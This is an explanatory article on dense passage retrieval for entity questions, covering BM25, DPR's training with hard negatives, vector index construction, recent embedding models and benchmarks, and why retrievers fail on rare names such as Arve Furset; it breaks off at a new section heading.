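# Dense passage retrieval for questions about entities, and how far retrieved text makes LLM answers and summaries reliable

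## Background: questions, passages and language models

Dense passage retrieval finds passages relevant to a question without relying on words that the two share. One neural network converts every passage in a collection into a list of numbers, a second converts the question in the same way, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. These passages usually serve as source text for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write an answer or a summary.

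Dense passage retrieval grew out of open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of documents without being told which document holds the answer. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?" as a typical question. The collection, called the corpus, is often English Wikipedia, but it can also be a company's files or a large part of the web.

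The running example is a simple question, "Where was Arve Furset born?", from *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021). Furset is a Norwegian composer and jazz keyboard player, and the first sentence of his Wikipedia article gives his birthplace as Askvoll, in western Norway. The question is easy to answer with the article open, but finding that article among more than five million others is hard.

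Running a neural network over all of Wikipedia for each question would be too slow to be practical, so most systems split the job in two. A fast component, the retriever, selects a small number of passages, which are short blocks of text cut from the documents. A slower and more capable model then works out the answer using only those passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each, and their retriever typically returns between 20 and 100 of them.

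### Finding passages by their words

Until about 2019 nearly every retriever in this field was lexical: it ranked passages by the words they shared with the question. The standard formula is BM25, and its fullest account is by Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the score is a sum over the words that occur in both:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\,\in\, q\,\cap\, p} w_t\cdot\frac{tf_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_t}$$

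The weight $w_t$ depends on how rare the word is in the corpus. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. With 21 million passages, a surname found in 20 of them gets a weight of about 14, and a word found in every tenth passage gets about 2.3. One match on "Furset" therefore counts as much as several matches on words like "born".

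The fraction limits the effect of repeating a word, where $tf_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. In a passage of average length, with the constant $k_1$ set to 1, one occurrence adds half of the word's weight to the score, two add two thirds, and ten add ten elevenths, so each repetition adds less than the one before. The remaining terms compare the passage's length, $dl$, with the average, $avdl$, so that long texts do not score higher merely because they contain more words. The constant $b$ sets the strength of that correction. The formula does not take word order into account.

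BM25 also takes little compute, because a passage that shares no word with the question scores zero and the program can skip it.

Keyword matching, as in BM25, works very well when the question contains a rare name. Karpukhin and colleagues tried "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" on both kinds of retriever. BM25 returned a passage that names the actor, Paul Kaye, beside the character. Their dense retriever returned the biography of the wrong actor, Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian who played someone with a similar name, Thor Heyerdahl.

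BM25 can fail when a question and a passage use different words for the same thing. For example, the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" is answered by a passage describing Sala Baker as "portraying the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy. BM25 doesn't match "bad guy" with "villain", and the shared title doesn't help because every other passage about the films contains it too. That example is only an illustration, but Karpukhin and colleagues report a real failure of the same sort. For "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", the top BM25 passage was about the governing bodies of British cycling and mentioned England and Ireland many times, while the dense retriever found the article on the Irish Sea.

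### Embeddings, language models and retrieval-augmented generation

Dense retrieval represents each text as a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. Lexical retrieval also uses vectors, in a sense, with one position for each word in the vocabulary and zeros in nearly all positions for any given passage. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, counted about nine million distinct word forms in Wikipedia, so a lexical vector would have about nine million positions. An embedding has a few hundred, and it is called "dense" because almost none of them is zero. No single position in an embedding stands for "villain" or "Furset". Training adjusts the network until questions land near the passages that answer them, which is how "bad guy" can end up close to "villain". However, embeddings compress the text, and a rare name is an obvious thing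 to lose.

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. To write, a program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on enormous amounts of text leaves many facts recoverable from the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers. These facts are called parametric knowledge, or model memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a language model named BART the opening words "The Sun" in a task of writing quiz clues. With no retrieved text, BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

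Lewis and colleagues list several drawbacks of model memory. It is hard to revise or extend, it gives little indication of where a statement came from, and models that rely on it sometimes produce "hallucinations", which are fluent but unsupported statements. To address these problems, they joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and called the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The language model in such a system is called the generator, and the passages it receives for one question are the retrieved context. Replacing the index updates the facts available to the system without retraining.

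In the simpler of their two versions, the generator takes the question $x$ joined to one retrieved passage $z$ at a time, and the system adds up the results:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the probability that the generator gives to the answer $y$ when it is given that passage. An answer supported by several highly ranked passages therefore gets a higher total probability. The sum runs over the $k$ nearest passages however far they are from the question, so a question about something absent from Wikipedia still gets $k$ passages. Present-day systems mostly put all the passages into one long input instead of computing this sum, but they too usually include the nearest passages whether or not they are useful.

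### Measuring retrieval and measuring answers

The standard score for a retriever is top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer. At k = 20, the question counts as a success if Furset's opening passage comes 14th, but as a failure if it comes 21st.

A program usually checks only whether the answer string appears in the passages, which can make the retriever look better than it is. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has, where the expected answer is "seven". One passage supports the answer by explaining that the state has seven congressional districts. Another contains the string but doesn't support the answer, because it mentions that Alabama is among seven states with a certain tax on food. "Askvoll"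 is much less likely to appear by chance, so the size of the problem depends on the questions.

Recall, an older measure from research on search engines, is the share of all the relevant passages in the corpus that the retriever returned. If four passages give Furset's birthplace and the first 20 results include only one of them, recall is 25%, but top-20 accuracy for that question is 100%. The two measures agree when only one relevant passage exists, and papers on question answering often write "recall" where they mean top-k accuracy. The difference hardly matters for a single fact, since one good passage is enough, but it matters a great deal for a summary, which can go wrong when the retriever misses relevant passages.

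The usual measure for the final answer is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after minor tidying such as lowercasing. "Askvoll Municipality" would fail against a reference list containing only "Askvoll". Exact match also ignores whether the retrieved passages support the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Many of those correct answers probably came from the model's memory, though a passage can also hold clues without containing the answer's exact words. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the retriever found a passage containing it.

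### From word counts to assistants that search

In 1972, Karen Spärck Jones proposed weighting words by their rarity. The idea led to TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a document by its rarity, and then to BM25, which Stephen Robertson and others developed in London in the 1980s and 1990s. Question-answering systems built on such search methods became elaborate. IBM's DeepQA, for example, combined Wikipedia with databases, dictionaries, news articles and books. In 2017, Chen and colleagues introduced DrQA, a simpler system that used only Wikipedia. It selected five articles by applying TF-IDF to words and word pairs, and then a neural network called the "reader" marked the span of text most likely to be the answer.

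In DrQA, only the reader learned from examples. Lee and colleagues' 2019 system, ORQA, trained the retriever as well. An untrained retriever searching 13 million blocks of text almost never finds a useful one to learn from, so they first gave it a practice task in which it received a sentence from Wikipedia and had to pick out the surrounding text. ORQA then beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points of exact match on three sets of questions from people who wanted to know the answer. BM25 stayed ahead on two sets whose writers already knew the answer, by 47.1 to 45.0 on TriviaQA and by 33.2 to 20.2 on SQuAD. Such writers give more hints in the question, and SQuAD's writers also reused words from the source paragraph, which they had in front of them. The advantage of dense retrieval over word matching therefore seems to depend on whether the person asking already knows the answer.

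In 2020 Karpukhin and colleagues dropped the practice task, trained only on pairs of questions and passages, and outperformed BM25 on four of five question sets. Their system, Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), gave the method its name, and Lewis and colleagues used it as the retriever in RAG the same year. In today's assistants, the retriever and the language model are less closely connected. The assistants search the web or a user's files, using whatever mix of lexical and dense methods the search engine uses, and place the results in the input of a general-purpose language model that usually wasn't trained jointly with the retriever. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), retrieval lets a model answer factual questions beyond its training data, but requires extra storage and extra computation for every answer.

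### Where an answer can go wrong

Between the question about Furset and a correct reply, a system can fail at five points.

- The passage is not in the corpus. Perhaps nobody wrote the fact down, or perhaps the preparation of the corpus removed it. Karpukhin and colleagues stripped out tables, lists and infoboxes, the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles. A birthplace that appeared only in the panel would be gone, although any visitor to the page could see it.
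- The retriever misses the passage. This is what happened with Furset. Sciavolino and colleagues list the first three passages from DPR: one on Gard Agdi, a figure in legendary Norse genealogies, one on Yrsa, a queen's daughter in another legend, and one on Arvid Noe, the alias of a Norwegian sailor.
- The passage lacks the fact. Cutting an article into 100-word blocks separates its contents, so a block on the songs Furset wrote for Norway's Eurovision contest is certainly about him and no help with his birthplace.
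- The generator misreads the passage. Furset studied in Trondheim. Given a text that mentions both places, a model could return the wrong one.
- The passage is false. Had a Wikipedia editor typed the wrong town, a generator that copied it faithfully would produce an answer with full support in the retrieved context, and the answer would still be wrong.

These failures can look identical to someone who sees only the answer, since each may produce a short sentence naming a Norwegian town. For example, if the retriever supplied the biography of Arve Moen Bergset, a folk singer and fiddler from Sandnessjøen, instead of Furset's, "Sandnessjøen" would look like a good answer.

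Developers can separate some of the failures by testing a system in stages, as Chen and colleagues did with DrQA on SQuAD questions. The reader scored 69.5% exact match when given the right paragraph, and 49.4% when given the right article but not told which paragraph to use. The full system, searching all of Wikipedia, scored 27.1%, even though at least one of the five articles it retrieved contained the answer string for 77.8% of the questions.

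The first drop, of 20 points, doesn't involve a retriever. The reader has the right article but picks the wrong span, often, Chen and colleagues suggest, from a sentence that is closely on topic. The second drop is harder to explain. If missed articles were the only cause, we would expect a score of roughly 38% (77.8% of 49.4), which leaves about 11 points unexplained. The most likely causes are the other retrieved articles, which add plausible wrong spans, and articles that contain the answer string by accident. These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because SQuAD's writers were looking at a particular paragraph and many of their questions are ambiguous without it.

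## How a dense retriever is trained and its vector index built

The leading embedding models of 2026 still follow the basic design of DPR, the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built, but they use larger networks and far more training data.

### Two encoders and a dot product

DPR's two networks both start as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words in text. DPR uses the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, which has about 110 million parameters. A program splits a text into words and word fragments, puts a special marker at the front and runs the sequence through the network, which produces 768 numbers for each position. DPR uses only the 768 numbers at the marker as the text's embedding.

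One copy of BERT, the question encoder $E_Q$, handles questions, and the other, the passage encoder $E_P$, handles passages. A passage's score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

If vectors had three numbers instead of 768, a question at (2, 0, 1) and a passage at (1, 3, 2) would score 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, while a passage at (−1, 3, 1) would score −1. Calling the highest-scoring passages the "nearest" is slightly imprecise, because a longer vector can score higher without pointing in a direction closer to the question's. This problem disappears if every vector has length 1, because the dot product of two vectors then equals the cosine of the angle between them. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), a comparison of four embedding models on 1.6 million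 scientific papers, rescales its vectors this way.

DPR encodes the question and the passage separately. A cross-encoder reads them together, so it can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage and usually judges relevance better, but it can't start until someone has asked the question. DPR scores a passage by taking the dot product of a question vector and a passage vector. The passage vector doesn't depend on the question, so a program can compute the vectors for the whole corpus in advance. Encoding Wikipedia took Karpukhin and colleagues roughly 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. A cross-encoder of the same size would have to do about that much work for every question, while DPR runs only the question through a network at search time.

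In exchange, everything that anyone might later ask about a passage has to fit into 768 numbers computed before the question exists.

### The loss, worked with numbers

BERT's training did not involve matching questions to answers, so the encoders need further training. Each example consists of a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that don't (the negatives). If the positive scores $s^+$ and the negatives score $s^-_1,\dots,s^-_n$, the loss is

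$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j^-}}$$

The fraction is the positive passage's exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of the positive and the negatives, and it behaves like the probability of picking the right passage. Training repeatedly adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. The loss is called contrastive because it compares the positive's score with the negatives' scores.

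If the right passage scores 5 and two wrong ones score 3 and 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. The right passage's share of the total is 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. If a wrong passage scoring 4.8 replaces the one scoring 3, its exponential is 121.5. The right passage still ranks first, but its share falls to 0.54 and the loss rises to about 0.61.

The decoy matters even more for what the encoders learn. Training pushes down a wrong passage's score with a force equal to that passage's share of the total. The passage with a score of 1 has a share of under 0.02, so it barely changes the encoders. The passage with a score of 3 has a share of 0.12, and the decoy has 0.45. For the question about Arve Furset's birthplace, a passage on photosynthesis would be an easy negative, while the biography of another Norwegian jazz pianist would be a hard one, because the encoders can lower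 its score only by representing something that distinguishes the two musicians.

Training a dense retriever requires passages that answer the training questions. For Natural Questions, annotators had already marked them in Wikipedia. Three of the other question sets came with answers but no usable passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. Much of DPR's training data therefore depended on BM25, the method DPR was meant to beat. When they tried this approach on Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%. Just 1,000 question-passage pairs were enough for DPR to overtake BM25 on that set.

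### Where the wrong passages come from

Any question has about 21 million wrong passages, and encoding even a few hundred of them for each training question would take a lot of computation. DPR therefore reuses passages already in memory. It trains on batches of 128 questions, each with its own right passage, and for each question the other 127 right passages serve as negatives, called in-batch negatives.

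DPR also adds one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer string. All 128 hard negatives in the batch are used for every question, so each question has 127 + 128 = 255 negatives. The networks encode only 384 texts per batch, and one matrix multiplication then computes all 32,768 question-passage scores.

Karpukhin and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributes, using development questions from Natural Questions:

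| Negatives per question | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6% | 63.1% | 78.3% |
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the same batch | 51.1% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 31 from the same batch | 52.1% | 70.8% | 82.1% |
| 127 from the same batch | 55.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
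| 31 from the same batch and 32 from BM25 | 65.0% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| 127 from the same batch and 128 from BM25 | 65.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |

The largest gain comes from hard negatives. Adding one per question to a batch of 32 raised top-5 accuracy by 13 points, while quadrupling the batch size without them raised it by less than 4. The gain at top-100 was only about 2 points, so hard negatives mostly improve the order near the top of the list. Using two BM25 negatives per question gave slightly worse results than using one. BM25 negatives on their own did worse than random ones at top-100, probably because encoders trained only on near misses learn less well to reject unrelated passages.

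Hard negatives also carry a risk, because some may be relevant passages that annotators did not mark. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined this risk at Baidu in *RocketQA*, using MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries with 8.8 million passages. Annotators had marked an average of 1.1 passages per question as relevant, and training treats every unmarked passage as irrelevant. Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them relevant. For the query "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the answer follows from the second-ranked passage, which gives 0.005 megahertz as 5 kilohertz, but nobody had marked it. An encoder trained on that example learns to give a relevant passage a low score.

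The damage was large. Their measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if a marked passage comes first, a half if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and nothing beyond the tenth place. The average, times 100, was 33.3 without hard negatives. When they took hard negatives straight from the dense retriever's own top results, it fell to 26.0. They then had a cross-encoder read the candidates and kept only those that it confidently scored as irrelevant, and the average rose to 36.4. Letting the cross-encoder label extra questions as further training data brought it to 37.0. (The measure relies on the same incomplete marks, so a retriever that puts a good unmarked passage first gets no credit for it.)

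DPR had largely avoided this problem by rejecting any hard negative that contained the answer string. This works for a short answer like "Askvoll" but not for one that takes a paragraph.

RocketQA improved retrieval more than it improved the final answers. On Natural Questions, its top 100 passages contained the answer for 88.5% of questions, compared with 85.4% for DPR. Replacing DPR's retriever with RocketQA's while keeping DPR's reader raised exact match from 41.5% to 42.0%, and retraining the reader raised it to 42.8%.

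### From articles to an index

DPR splits a copy of English Wikipedia dated 20 December 2018 into 21,015,324 non-overlapping passages of 100 words each. In early trials, fixed-length passages worked better than natural paragraphs, and overlapping passages brought no advantage.

Each passage begins with the title of its article. Without the title, a passage from the middle of Furset's biography might refer to him and his band only as "he" and "the band", and no encoder could link it to Furset.

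The index's 21,015,324 vectors of 768 numbers each take up about 65 GB at four bytes a number. The passages take up roughly 13 GB, assuming six characters a word, so the index is about five times as large as the text.

The simplest way to search the index is to compute all 21 million dot products and keep the passages with the highest scores. This exact search takes about 16 billion multiplications per question, which is feasible on a GPU. Qu and colleagues searched this way using FAISS, Facebook's open-source library for searching large collections of vectors. Most large systems use approximate search, which looks at a small part of the index and usually finds the same passages.

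Karpukhin and colleagues used HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a method that links every vector to a number of its neighbours. A search starts at one vector, compares the question with the vectors linked to it, moves to the best match and repeats until no linked vector is a better match. The search begins in upper layers that hold only a sparse sample of the vectors, which lets it cover long distances in a few steps. DPR's index stored 512 neighbours per vector, which adds at least another 43 GB at four bytes a link. The search kept track of 128 candidates.

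Inverted lists instead save time by using a clustering program to divide the vectors into, say, 4,096 groups. A search checks only the groups whose centres are closest to the question's vector. If it checks 32 groups, it compares the question with about 164,000 vectors, under 1% of the total. It misses any good passage whose vector is in an unchecked group, even if that vector lies just outside the groups it checked.

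Product quantization saves memory by cutting each vector into short pieces, for example 96 pieces of 8 numbers, and replacing each piece with the closest of 256 typical patterns. One byte is enough to record the choice of pattern, so a vector shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 96 and the whole index from 65 GB to about 2 GB. For each question, the program builds a table of the dot products of every piece of the question vector with every pattern, and a passage's score is the sum of 96 values from that table. These scores are approximate, so passages with nearly equal scores can swap places. Systems often correct for this by keeping the full vectors on disk and rescoring the best few hundred candidates.

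Engineers measure how closely these shortcuts match exact search by their recall, used here in a narrower sense than usual to mean the share of the k nearest vectors that the fast search returns. A recall of 95% at k = 20 means that one of the 20 nearest passages is missing on average. If only one passage in the corpus holds the answer and misses fall at random, the fast search will miss it for about 5% of the questions where exact search would have found it. If ten passages hold the answer, the fast search will almost never miss them all. But misses probably don't fall at random, since a vector that few others link to is harder to reach in an HNSW graph. Searching more candidates or opening more groups raises recall but slows the search. Recall doesn't measure whether the passages are useful, so even at 100% all 20 could be irrelevant to the question.

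Dense indexes are slow to build. After the 8.8 hours of encoding, Karpukhin and colleagues needed another 8.5 hours on one server to build the HNSW graph, while a BM25 index of the same passages took about 30 minutes.

The advantage seems to reverse at search time, when DPR handled 995 questions a second and BM25 handled 23.7 per processor thread. The comparison is uneven because the dense index sat in memory while BM25 read from files, and the server's processor model runs 40 threads. If BM25's speed scaled perfectly across them, it would reach about 950 questions a second.

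### How an index goes stale

A vector index doesn't update itself when its source text changes. DPR's index has no vector for an article written in 2019, and if an editor corrected someone's birthplace that year, the index still leads to the old text. Adding small changes takes fairly little computation, because only the new passages have to be encoded, but removing old vectors from a graph takes more care.

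Replacing the passage encoder takes much more work, because the index's owner has to encode the whole corpus again. Two networks trained separately assign their numbers differently, so a question vector from one can't be meaningfully compared with passage vectors from the other. Anyone who rents an embedding model through an API has to re-encode their corpus when the provider retires the model.

Researchers try to avoid re-encoding. In one experiment, Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever and reader together but froze the passage encoder, so that the existing index stayed valid while the question encoder changed. This approach scored 39.8% exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 41.5% when they trained the two parts separately. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's developers added the ability to embed images of documents to a model released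 in December 2026. They left the text embeddings unchanged so that customers could keep their existing text indexes.

### There is no "not found"

A dense retriever always returns the k passages nearest to the question, even when none of them is close to the question.

Suppose a user asks where Arne Fursvold, a composer invented for this example, was born. BM25 would find no passage containing the surname, and a program could detect that the rarest and most important search term had matched nothing. The dense retriever would still turn the question into 768 numbers and return 20 passages, quite possibly about real Norwegian musicians, with nothing in the list to show that Fursvold doesn't exist.

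Rejecting passages that score below a fixed threshold is an unreliable remedy, because the loss depends only on the differences between the scores of passages for the same question. If we add 100 to every score in the earlier example, the right passage has 105 and the wrong ones 103 and 101, but the factor $e^{100}$ cancels from the fraction and the loss is still 0.14. Training therefore leaves the overall level of the scores free to vary from one question to the next, so a score of 80 could indicate a good match for one question and a poor match for another.

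DPR's training data add to the difficulty because every example has a right passage. Karpukhin and colleagues discarded the questions for which they couldn't find one, so the encoders were never trained on a question whose correct result was an empty list.

A reranker can partly fill this gap. Many current systems use this slower model to read each retrieved passage together with the question. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reranker, trained at Alibaba, that completes a prompt with "yes" or "no". Its score compares the probabilities of those two words. The model was trained on examples of both answers, so a low score for every passage suggests that the search found nothing relevant. However, someone still has to choose the cut-off, and a relevant passage may lack the answer.

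### What DPR achieved in 2020

DPR's reputation comes from a comparison on five sets of questions. The table gives top-20 accuracy, and its last column shows results for a single DPR model trained on all the sets except SQuAD.

| Question set | BM25 | DPR, trained on that set | DPR, trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 59.1% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 66.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
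| WebQuestions (Google's search suggestions) | 55.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| CuratedTREC (search-research contests and the web) | 70.9% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| SQuAD (written from a given paragraph) | 68.8% | 63.2% | 51.6% |

On SQuAD, DPR retrieved less accurately than BM25 even after training on SQuAD's own questions, and the final answers were also worse, with 29.8% exact match against 38.1% for BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this is partly because SQuAD's writers borrowed wording from their paragraphs and partly because the training data was narrow, with all the paragraphs coming from only about 500 articles. The 51.6% in the last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a dense retriever on new material, because it measures performance on a kind of question the encoders were not trained on.

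DPR transferred well to questions similar to those it was trained on. A version trained only on Natural Questions reached 86.3% on CuratedTREC, above the 79.8% of the version trained on CuratedTREC's 1,125 questions. On WebQuestions it reached 69.9%, slightly below the 73.2% of the version trained on that set's 2,474 questions but far above BM25's 55.0%.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried adding the two scores, as BM25 plus 1.1 times the dot product. On SQuAD the mixture found the answer for 71.5% of questions, better than either method alone. On Natural Questions it found the answer for 76.6%, compared with 78.4% for DPR alone.

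### The embedding models of 2025 and 2026

DPR is now a historical baseline. Its successors start from large language models instead of BERT. Qwen3-Embedding, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2025, comes in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per vector. The first Gemini Embedding model, described in *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025), starts from Google's Gemini and produces vectors of 3,072 numbers. The largest Qwen3 model has about 70 times as many parameters as each of DPR's encoders, but its vectors are only about five times as long.

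Both teams kept the contrastive loss with in-batch negatives, but they use cosine similarity divided by a small constant, the temperature $\tau$. Karpukhin and colleagues had found that cosine worked worse than the plain dot product, perhaps because they didn't divide it by a temperature. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with 255 negatives, the right passage would get a probability of only 3% even if it scored 1 and all the others scored −1. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 increases the gap between the scores from 2 to 40, which raises the probability to practically 100%.

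The newer recipes also address the problem of false negatives raised in RocketQA. For Gemini Embedding, Lee and colleagues first trained a model without hard negatives, used it to find each question's nearest passages, had Gemini grade them, and took the lowest-graded one as the hard negative. Zhang and colleagues instead leave a supposed negative out of the loss if it scores more than 0.1 above the right passage. If the right passage scores 0.70, for example, a negative that scores 0.82 is left out. This rule will exclude many good passages that nobody had marked as correct, but it also removes the model's worst mistakes from its training. If the encoder strongly prefers the biography of the wrong musician, the rule discards that biography even though the encoder needs it as a training example.

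Most of the growth has been in the training data. DPR was trained on about 59,000 Natural Questions examples, while Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million training pairs, many of them by writing questions for existing documents. They varied the length, difficulty and language of the questions and assigned imaginary roles to the people asking. These measures are sensible because a model that sees the document while writing a question may, like SQuAD's writers, borrow the document's words. Zhang and colleagues used about 12 million of the best pairs in a second round of training.

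Longer vectors need more storage. At 4,096 numbers each, vectors for DPR's 21 million passages would take 344 GB. Developers therefore train many current models so that the beginning of a vector can also be used alone. Gemini Embedding's training loss was computed on the first 768 numbers, the first 1,536, and all 3,072, so users can keep just the first 768 or 1,536. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which presents a small model for text and other media, reports that scores on text and code benchmarks fall only minimally when vectors are shortened to 256 numbers. At that length, the vectors for DPR's passages would take about 22 GB.

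Dense retrievers are usually evaluated on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), whose multilingual version covers more than 250 languages. Most MTEB retrieval tasks use a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when more of the first ten results are relevant and when the relevant ones rank nearer the top.

| Model | Developer | Released | Multilingual retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | OpenAI | January 2024 | 59.3 |
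| Gemini Embedding | Google | March 2025 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | Alibaba | June 2025 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | Alibaba | June 2025 | 70.9 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Google | March 2026 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Embed, 1 billion parameters | NVIDIA | July 2026 | 71.1 |

The top scores have barely moved since mid-2025, but smaller models now reach them. The last figure comes from NVIDIA, whose previous text model of that size scored 59.6.

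Developers have put much of their recent effort into media other than text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that places text, images, video and audio in one vector space. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced its public preview on 10 March. It scores about 2 points higher than its predecessor on text retrieval. Adding other media can lower performance on text, however. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version that also accepts images averages 67.9 across all the multilingual text tasks, compared with 70.6 for the text-only model of the same size.

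The top-ranked embedding model can change within months. Gemini Embedding led the multilingual ranking in March 2025, and Qwen3-Embedding overtook it in June. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) presents the NVIDIA model that led on 21 October. In a later snapshot in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, the largest Qwen3 model was fourth overall and Gemini Embedding fifth. Many of the best models are free to download, but the companies behind them rarely release their full training data and code, a complaint Xie (2026) makes in *OpenEmbed* about models that handle several media.

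Small differences in rank deserve little weight. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) stresses that the order depends critically on how one combines scores from very different tasks. Developers can also train on data that resemble the test. Lee and colleagues left out many of MTEB's own training sets because each improved results mainly on its own test questions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, introduced the retrieval benchmark RTEB in October 2025 to address this problem. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025), it combines public test sets with private ones that developers can't see. However, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard has temporarily removed the column for private results. NVIDIA reports a score of 78.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Embed, which put it first in July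 2026. Oldridge reports that the family still held the lead on 30 November.

RTEB's tasks come from fields such as law, finance, health care and programming, and MTEB sorts its tasks by type, such as retrieval, classification or clustering. Neither has a separate score for questions about obscure people and places, so a retriever can have a high average score and still do badly on them.

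## Why questions about rare and same-named entities fail

A question is entity-grounded if only evidence about the particular thing it names can answer it. "Where was Arve Furset born?" is entity-grounded because replacing only the name with another pianist's changes the answer. "How does a piano produce sound?" isn't, because any good passage on pianos can answer it.

Questions about rare and same-named entities are hard for a dense retriever. The biographies of two Norwegian pianists, for example, resemble each other in nearly everything except the names. A retriever that represents "birthplace of a Norwegian musician" well and "Furset" badly will therefore return passages that seem relevant but are about the wrong person.

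### EntityQuestions

Sciavolino and colleagues built EntityQuestions, which includes the Furset question, to measure this weakness. They started with facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's volunteer-maintained companion database, which stores each fact as a triple such as (Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll). They chose 24 relations, wrote a question template for each and filled in up to 1,000 names per template. The facts came from a collection that pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences, so the corpus should contain evidence for every answer. They left out relations with few possible answers, such as gender, because too many passages would contain the right word by accident.

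The table shows top-20 accuracy for some of the relations. The template for birthplaces, for example, is "Where was [E] born?", with [E] standing for the entity's name.

| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average of 24 relations | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| Birthplace | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
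| Husband or wife | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Son or daughter | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |
| Headquarters | 70.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Capital city | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Author | 75.7% | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Country of location | 64.2% | 67.7% | 61.5% |

DPR leads BM25 by 16 points on Natural Questions but trails it by 22 on EntityQuestions. BM25 beats the DPR version trained on Natural Questions on 21 of the 24 relations and loses by less than 3 points on the other three. The widest gaps are on questions about people.

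DPR's wrong results often involve names spelled similarly to the one in the question. For "Where was Mason Proper founded?", about a rock band from Michigan, it returned passages on the American statesman George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. For "Who was Veep created by?", about a television comedy, the first two results were both about Beep the Meep, an alien from a *Doctor Who* comic strip. The encoder seems to have preserved only an approximate form of each name.

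The problem also affects REALM, a dense retriever from 2020 whose early training included filling in blanked-out names and dates. When Sciavolino and colleagues tested it, REALM averaged 59.9%, while BM25 reached 79.5% on the same passages, which were longer than DPR's.

However, EntityQuestions favours word matching. Its template questions are short and plain, and they use the name as Wikidata records it, which is usually how Wikipedia writes it too. BM25 would lose most of its advantage if a user misspelled "Furset".

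### Rare names and the passage encoder

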